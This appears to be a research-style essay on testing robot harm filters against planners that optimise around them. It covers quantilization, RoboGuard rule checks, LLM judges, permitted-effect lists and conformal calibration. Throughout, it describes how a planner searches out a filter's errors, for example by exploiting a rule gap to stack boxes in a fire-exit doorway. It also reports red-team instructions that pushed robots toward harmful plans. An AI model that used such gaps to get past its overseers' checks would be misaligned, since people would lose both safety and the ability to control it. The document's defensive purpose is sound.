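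The bound gives little protection when the trusted plans are often harmful. If people block the exit in 1 job out of 50 and those jobs are among the fastest, every plan in the top 1 percent could block it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same effect in a small numerical model. The average true reward was 0.31 before any selection. When the proxy's errors inflated the scores of rare outputs, a method that limited departure from the starting distribution raised the true reward to 0.60. A method of the same kind could lower the true reward to 0.04, while the proxy reward rose to 0.87, when the largest error inflated the score of an output that was already common.

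Repetition also weakens the bound, because even a 1 percent risk per job adds up over many jobs. If the robot quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan instead of the whole plan, the 1/q factors multiply, so even with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence could become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey adds that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the task rating measures. Suppose the hidden effects of ordinary plans range from −1,000 to +1,000 and average zero. Harm may still be common, because hidden benefits could cancel it out in the average, and the quantilizer might select only the harmful plans. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

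Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. A car meant to drive to a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball indefinitely. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the faulty reward. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than simple imitation of human play at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Lack of data could be part of the reason, because the top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

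Softer selection, which draws a candidate at random but favors higher scores, doesn't need a trusted distribution of human actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates on models that control a robot from images and instructions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of its tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations under every type of error.

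*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers HedgeTune, a method for finding the best strength of selection, and reports that hedged selection clearly outperformed always taking the top-rated answer. But engineers need some measurements of real safety to find the strength at which it peaks. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalises answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, much as Seo and colleagues' filter treated uncertain predictions as failures. With this penalty, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but the penalty would not catch an ordinary sentence about boxes and a rear door.

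### Written rules grounded in the scene

A rule such as "do not block exits" doesn't depend on cosine similarity, but someone has to work out what it means in a particular building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to do this. The model receives the general rules, a list of the robot's commands and a map of the objects and areas around it. It considers each rule in turn and translates it into linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". If the map includes a person, for example, "do not harm anyone" may become a rule that the robot must never drive to that person's position.

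An exact procedure then checks the planner's commands against these rules. If the plan breaks a rule, it is replaced with one that satisfies them all. The check itself doesn't use similarity, so it can't mistake "go to the person" for "do not go to the person".

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with instructions designed to make a robot plan harmful actions, including blocking an emergency exit. They ran 210 trials of each method across an indoor laboratory, an office floor and an outdoor area. RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful plans from 92.3 to 2.3 percent. When testers also had access to its internal state, the share was 5.2 percent. The robot still completed all its safe tasks. On a real robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded.

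In the office tests, removing the model's written reasoning raised the share of harmful plans from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The check is exact, so the increase came from worse rules. In one example without reasoning, the model left out the person on the map and banned the robot from a doorway entirely.

The version of that example with reasoning also has a gap. According to the model's reasoning, the robot must not block the doorway and so must leave it immediately. But the model's formula only requires the robot to leave eventually, so the robot could stand there for an hour. The formula also applies only to the robot's own position, so a warehouse robot could put ten boxes in the doorway, drive away and still satisfy the rule.

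Ravichandran and colleagues point out that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map. In one test, they told the robot to find and collide with a person. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about people and allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard produced a rule and blocked the collision. A camera can detect a person as the robot approaches but may not reveal that an unmarked door is a fire exit.

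### A language model as judge

PROTEA uses a language model instead of a list of rules. The model reads the plan and a description of the environment, then decides whether the plan is malicious. The simplest version judges the whole plan at once. The full version first removes objects the plan doesn't involve, then judges one action at a time and updates the environment after each.

Altaweel and colleagues inserted harmful behaviours into copies of 750 household plans, including fire hazards, contamination and the loss of important items. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They reported each judge's recall (the share of harmful plans it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged plans that were harmful). The table compares three judges.

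| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Precision, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.940 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.807 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.855 | 0.963 | 0.856 | 0.754 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.946 | 0.689 |

Judging each step separately made these models raise more false alarms without improving their recall. For example, they flagged a robot for approaching a rubbish bin, switching a light on again or throwing away clean towels. Three other models, LLaMA3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, caught only 79, 53 and 51 percent of the harmful plans when judging each plan as a whole. Removing irrelevant objects and judging each step separately helped them considerably, especially when the harmful steps were far apart. All six models are now old, and current ones would probably miss fewer harmful plans.

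Precision in this test doesn't predict what share of alarms would be correct in a warehouse, because precision depends on how common harmful plans are. A judge that catches 94 percent of harmful plans and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones has a precision of 0.90 if half the plans are harmful. If only one plan in 100 is harmful, its precision is 0.09, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false.

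The judge could catch the blocked exit if the environment description includes the exit. It can connect "boxes by the rear door" with "the rear door is a fire exit" even though neither phrase mentions harm.

### Has the problem only moved to another critic?

A language model that judges plans is also a learned critic, so a planner can search for its errors. Altaweel and colleagues judged each plan once, so their results don't show how well the judges would perform against a search. Even the best judge missed 4.5 percent of harmful plans. After a rejection, PROTEA has the robot make a new plan. If the robot kept proposing harmful plans and each had an independent 4.5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass within 15 attempts about half the time.

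RoboGuard's most demanding trials included some search, in which each instruction was revised using feedback from the system, with about 15 queries per attempt. A planner might examine thousands of candidates, so the 5.2 percent figure may not hold for a longer search.

Swapping a cosine score for a judge that reads the plan removes some errors rather than replacing them with others, because the judge can use word order, negation and the connections between steps. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation than smaller ones, and a capable judge may have a similar advantage over a small encoder. How engineers use the judge probably matters as much as which model they choose. If the planner searches against a low-compute filter and the judge sees only the winning plan, the search has not selected for errors that the judge alone makes. This protection disappears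 if the planner keeps submitting plans until one passes, and it does not cover errors that the filter and the judge share, such as those caused by a fire exit missing from the map.

RoboGuard goes further by having the language model write its rules from the map without access to the planner's proposal, so the plan's wording can't influence it. The same rules can also be used to check thousands of candidate plans, as long as the map stays the same. The model no longer misjudges individual plans, but it can leave gaps in the rules. A search can then find plans that satisfy every rule and still do harm, as with the boxes in the doorway, and a planner optimized for speed will use any gap that saves time.

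### Permitting only listed effects

All these checks need some representation of harm. *Worrying about the Vase*, an early essay by Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, instead proposes listing the changes an agent is allowed to cause and penalising all others. The agent keeps probabilities for what each object is. If an object was almost certainly a vase and is now almost certainly a pile of shards, probability has moved from one class to another. Unless "vase to shards" is on the list, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the amount of probability that moved.

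If the agent may make only changes on a list of harmless ones, engineers don't have to think of every possible accident. When they leave a harmless change off the list, the agent misses an opportunity, whereas a filter for listed harms lets through any harm they leave out.

In a test with 100 randomly generated grid worlds, agents had to reach a goal quickly and received no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. The agent with a list finished every world without a side effect at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise. The setting was simple, and the program already knew how to divide the world into objects.

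TurnTrout also describes a version for learned vector spaces. It records permitted changes as before-and-after pairs of points and penalises a new change by its distance from the nearest permitted pair. This brings back the weakness of an embedding-based score, because a planner could search for harmful changes whose vectors lie close to permitted ones.

A list of permitted destinations would protect the fire exit, but a list of object classes would not, since a box moved to the rear door is still a box. If the list permits moving boxes only from the aisle to storeroom B, the robot can't stack them by the door, even if nobody at the warehouse knows the door is a fire exit. The job then takes 40 minutes instead of 10. If the storeroom is full, the robot stops and has to ask for an addition to the list, and a tired supervisor may approve the space by the rear door.

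A list of physical changes also misses some harms. In TurnTrout's example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data but leaves the drive looking the same. An agent might also avoid the penalty by causing damage slowly, because the method discounts small changes as sensor noise. And if the agent starts to treat a tiled floor as many separate tiles, removing one may no longer count as breaking the floor.

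The penalty can also make an agent interfere with people. If it applies to every unlisted change, whoever causes it, a robot could reduce its penalty by stopping a worker from opening a crate. TurnTrout called this clinginess and considered it a serious unsolved problem for all penalties on side effects. One commenter thought the whole approach suited cleaning robots but would stop helping at some point between them and a superintelligence. A robot that moves boxes is at the easier end of that range. Its engineers could restrict it to a list of permitted destinations, which avoids the incentive to interfere because there is no penalty to reduce.

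The remedies address different errors, and most of them protect the fire exit only under some condition.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost | Does it protect the fire exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor with antonyms subtracted | High scores for topic alone | Weaker scores | No |
| Several anchors | Harms far from a single anchor | More false alarms | No |
| Trained classifier | Information in the vector that cosine ignores | Labelled examples | No, if the description omits the exit |
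| Predicted results and a separate describer | Wording chosen by the planner | Many model calls | If the map marks it and the describer mentions it |
| Adversarial training | Kinds of failure that testers have found | Repeated testing and labelling | Only by blocking all similar descriptions |
| Quantilization | Rare misses that a search favours | Slower plans | If trusted plans rarely block it |
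| Rules grounded in the scene | Misread or reworded plans | Good rules and a current map | If the map marks it and a rule covers boxes |
| Language model as judge | Harm spread over several steps | Model calls and false alarms | If the judge is told about it |
| List of permitted effects | Harms that nobody listed | Useful plans ruled out | If the list restricts destinations |

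## How can a harm score be tested before a planner searches against it?

The risk from a harm filter's mistakes depends on which actions the planner picks. Counting the filter's mistakes on descriptions that people have labelled harmful or harmless doesn't measure this risk, because the count depends on which descriptions were collected. Suppose two filters each miss 10 of 1,000 harmful test descriptions. The first misses slow, clumsy plans that no planner would want, and the second misses the fastest shortcuts in the warehouse. A planner that takes the fastest passing plan will rarely do harm with the first filter but will do it regularly with the second.

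Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for generalising from a safety test. The test needs enough cases, the cases have to resemble those in deployment, and success has to reflect more than learning to pass that particular test. A bigger test set helps only with the first condition. The planner undermines the other two, because it chooses which cases arise and may have been trained on the score.

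### Setting the threshold by calibration

The warehouse filter's threshold of 0.30 was arbitrary. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to set a threshold at which a filter misses no more than a chosen share of new failures. Agrawal and colleagues used this method to decide how closely a state must resemble the user's failure image before their filter treats it as a failure.

They collected pairs of images that count as the same failure (for the simulated car, positions within half a metre of each other) and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. Let N be the number of pairs and α the acceptable miss rate. They sorted the negatives of the similarities from smallest to largest and took the value in position

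⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For a text filter, each pair would be a harmful action's description and the harm anchor. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, the position is 0.95 × 100 = 95. Because the harm scores are negated, the 95th smallest value corresponds to the fifth-lowest harm score. If the five lowest harm scores are 0.11, 0.16, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.24, the threshold is 0.24, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.24 or higher.

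The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose one new harmful action is added to the 99 old ones and all 100 are sorted by harm score. If nothing sets the new action apart from the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. It gets past the filter only if it lands in one of the lowest five, so the filter flags it with 95 percent probability. This holds even with a bad embedding model, but the threshold then ends up very low and the filter flags many harmless actions.

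The 5 percent miss rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. About one in 20 sets of 99 actions would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 9 percent. Small sets also can't support strict targets. At α = 0.01, the threshold falls to the lowest score, 0.11. At α = 0.005, the formula calls for the 100th of 99 values, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to block everything. N must be at least 1/α − 1, so a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 labelled harmful actions.

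Calibration worked as intended in the simulated car. When Agrawal and colleagues changed the labels so that "the same failure" meant within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

### How a planner breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. This holds for a harmful action drawn at random from the same source, but not for one that a planner has selected.

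Suppose the filter's true miss rate is exactly 5 percent, and the planner generates 20 independent harmful shortcuts that are all faster than any harmless plan. The filter blocks all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the robot does harm about 64 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds, because each shortcut had a 95 percent chance of being flagged, but the robot only carries out actions that pass the filter, so any harmful action it carries out is one the filter missed.

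Agrawal and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers the similarity measure, but the filter decides using the safety value, which reinforcement learning only approximates. They prove that using the same threshold for both would be correct if the value were exact, and they assume that the errors are small. Calibrating the value directly would require labels for states from which failure is already unavoidable. For the car, they set α at 0.005, yet the finished filter rated 8.2 percent of unsafe states as safe. This didn't violate the guarantee, because the two figures measure different things, but a user could easily confuse them.

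Seo and colleagues used conformal calibration to set the limit on how much their networks may disagree. They calibrated on whole trajectories because consecutive steps of one drive depend on each other and so aren't exchangeable. The calibration guarantees that the filter will classify most familiar steps as familiar, which limits false alarms. It can't guarantee that the filter will flag unfamiliar steps, because the calibration data contain none.

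Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, put a calibrated failure detector inside the planner and required every plan to stay in a region of the vector space that contains most of the calibration data. This should exclude the strangest plans, but a search may still find the detector's errors within the region. Nath and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. They support this assumption by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starting points and goals.

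### Calibrating for a planner that changes

Some recent methods drop the assumption that the planner leaves the data unchanged, and each puts another assumption in its place.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy whose past actions people have labelled, and a new policy optimised for the task. They estimate the new policy's risk by reweighting the old data. If the new policy is 80 times as likely to take some action, each recorded instance of it counts 80 times. Picking the boldest policy whose estimated risk looks acceptable would favour policies whose risk happens to be underestimated. So they build the choice into the calibration, with a limit β on how far the new policy may depart from the old one:

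new probability of a, before rescaling = min(p_new(a), β × p_safe(a))

One method is to raise β from a very low value and stop before the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the tolerance.

In the earlier training example, the original policy blocked the exit 1 time in 100, and heavy training for speed raised this to 80 times in 100. With β = 1.05, the formula cuts the probability of blocking the exit from 0.80 to 0.0105 and leaves the storeroom's 0.20 unchanged. After rescaling so that the two add up to 1, the robot blocks the exit 5 percent of the time. This only works if the old data list blocked exits as harmful. If the labels came from the harm score, the estimated risk would be zero and β would keep rising without limit.

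The guarantee also requires a safe policy that is within the tolerance, an environment that doesn't change, and known action probabilities under both policies. Those probabilities are hard to get for a planner that improves its best plan over hundreds of rounds. The guarantee applies only to exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues had to approximate in practice.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), a car plans around a pedestrian who reacts to how it drives. Each change of plan changes the pedestrian's behaviour and makes the old calibration data obsolete. The method therefore widens the safety distance by the most that the new plan could shift the pedestrian's path. For example, if the data support 1.2 metres and the shift is at most 0.3 metres, the car keeps 1.5 metres away, collects new data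 under the new plan, and calibrates again. This requires a safe plan to start from and a known limit on how strongly small changes in driving affect people. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem when several agents update their safety margins.

I doubt that anyone could state such a limit for action descriptions, where changing "withhold" to "administer" reverses the effect.

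Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume instead that the change follows something observable, such as traffic density. They train a model to generate synthetic data for whatever density the vehicle encounters, then calibrate on that data. The search budget is also observable, so engineers could in principle calibrate a harm filter separately for each budget, though they would first need to know what the planner does at each one.

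### What a clean test supports

Suppose a filter catches every one of n independent harmful test actions. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the short version for samples above 30. For AI safety tests, Kaur gives a figure of 299 clean trials for a rate of 1 percent. The requirement is lower at 90 percent confidence, where *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure rate of 5 percent.

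By this rule, 30,000 clean tests support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. At that rate, if a planner generated 100,000 harmful candidates, the score would miss about ten, and the planner could choose any of them. Engineers would need nearly six million clean tests to be confident of a 95 percent chance that the score catches all 100,000.

The tests also have to be independent. If engineers write 300 hazards in 100 wordings each, they have 30,000 descriptions, but the wordings of one hazard may pass or fail together. In the worst case, they have only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1 percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in AI developers' published safety results. One count came from repeated runs of a single task, and others counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. The paper also notes that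 a reported rate of 0 percent may not mean zero failures if the number of trials isn't stated.

Choosing a filter by its test results also makes those results an unreliable estimate of its harm rate. Suppose 20 versions all let the robot do harm in 1 percent of jobs, and engineers test each on 100 jobs. Each version has a 37 percent chance of showing no harm, so at least one of the 20 is almost certain to do so. The engineers need to test the version they choose again on new jobs.

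### Running the planner

The 3/n rule is much more useful if each test is a complete run of the planner. Then 3,000 jobs without harm support a harm rate of at most 1 in 1,000 jobs, however many candidates the planner examined in each. The jobs should be a random sample of those the robot will do, and the test should use the same planner, describer, filter and search budget as the warehouse will.

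People or a simulator then have to label the selected actions by what happened. If the harm score supplies the labels, every selected action counts as safe because it already passed that score. Labels based on the action description are little better, since the description may have left out the fire exit. In the warehouse, the inspector would have to try the rear door. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for them.

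*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, has a suitable scheme for classifying test runs. It checks after each run whether everything that worked before still works, and sorts the runs into clean successes, dangerous successes, clean failures and destructive failures. If the robot cleared the aisle by stacking the boxes by the rear door, that would be a dangerous success. A test that recorded only whether the aisle was clear would count it as a success.

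Next, engineers should repeat the same jobs with different search budgets and plot the share of selected actions that are harmful. Each harmful action selected is a miss, because it passed the filter. The table shows invented counts of harmful choices in 3,000 jobs for three filters.

| Search budget | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 121 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 118 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 125 | 31 |
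| 10,000 | 0 | 120 | 190 |

Filter B fails in about 4 percent of jobs at every budget. It probably lacks some fact about those jobs, so a smaller search wouldn't help. Filter C shows no failures with 10 candidates, but its failure rate rises steadily as the budget grows, so a test at a small budget would be badly misleading. Choosing at random among the passing candidates, as Wachi and colleagues did in their simulation, would show whether the planner's preference for fast plans causes that rise.

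There seems to be no published curve of this kind for a text harm filter. The nearest result comes from Prinster and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a small language model to improve artificial sequences that imitate a problem in biology. Without their control method, the share of sequences that broke the problem's rules quickly rose to over 80 percent. The rise came from training rather than a larger search, and a broken rule is not a harm, but a test of the original model would not have predicted the rise.

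The fourth step is to repeat the test with a harm score that nobody has used to tune the planner, preferably one with a different embedding model and different example sentences. Engineers should first set both filters to refuse the same share of safe actions and compare them on harmful actions that no planner selected. Suppose each filter misses 5 percent of those. If the robot then does harm in 4 percent of jobs with the original score and 0.5 percent with the new one, the planner has probably learned the original score's errors. Equal results are harder to interpret, because both scores may lack the same facts. Engineers also can't reuse the new score for this test once they have trained the planner on it.

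Finally, engineers have to try a random sample of the refused actions in a simulator to measure how many safe actions the filter refuses. They should also count the jobs for which the planner finds no acceptable plan. A filter that works mainly by stopping the planner, as two did in Mootz and colleagues' maze experiments, could pass every other step of the test.

### Rare jobs and unseen failures

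Even 3,000 jobs are few compared with what a fleet of robots does in a year. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each test query, they estimate the probability p of the unwanted behaviour, which can be far below 1 percent, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

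For a robot, each query would be a job, and p would be the chance that the planner does harm on it. The method assumes the test jobs and later jobs come from the same distribution. If no test building has an unmarked fire exit, the ten riskiest jobs contain no information about one.

A test may also reveal several kinds of failure without showing how many more there are. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next run shows a new kind. If four kinds each appear once in 2,000 runs, that chance is about 4/2,000, or 0.2 percent. Engineers who check this figure after every run and stop when it looks low will tend to stop too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit that stays valid however often someone checks it. On records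 of real coding agents, it was tighter than the Good–Turing limits they compared it with. Extensions allow for test tasks drawn from a different distribution and for automatic labels that are sometimes wrong.

The limit applies only to new kinds of failure, so known kinds need fixing separately. The count must restart after each fix, because the planner's next fastest plan may never have come up in the test.

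### Which results should stop deployment

Suppose the warehouse accepts at most one harmful choice in 1,000 jobs and tests 3,000 jobs. If there are no harmful choices, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate meets the target. If there are seven or more, they can be equally confident that the rate is above the target, and deployment should stop. One to six would be inconclusive, and more runs would be needed. But even one blocked exit is a reason to stop until engineers know the cause, because the robot may block the same door every day.

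A harm rate that is still rising at the intended search budget should also stop deployment, even if it is below the target, unless something prevents the robot from searching further. A large gap between the familiar score and the new one should stop deployment too. A filter that refuses too many safe actions isn't ready either, because the tested threshold is unlikely to be kept once the filter is in use.

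A clean result is inconclusive if it comes from too few jobs, from a smaller search budget or a weaker planner than the robot will use, or from labels based on the descriptions. A single miss proves that the filter has a weakness, but it isn't always stronger evidence about the harm rate than a clean result. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that must distinguish a suspected harm rate from half that rate. If the suspected rate is 1 percent, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. If it is below about 0.13 percent, the single harmful output carries more. The value of a clean result also depends on how often the procedure finds harm in unsafe systems and in safe ones. In another of Kaur's examples, the procedure finds harm in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so one clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine.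 If the procedure also finds harm in 85 percent of safe systems, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5.

Engineers can estimate the first of those rates by deliberately damaging the filter. They might delete the fire exit from the map in some test buildings and check whether the procedure reports the blocked door. If it doesn't, its clean results for the undamaged filter are very weak evidence that the filter works.
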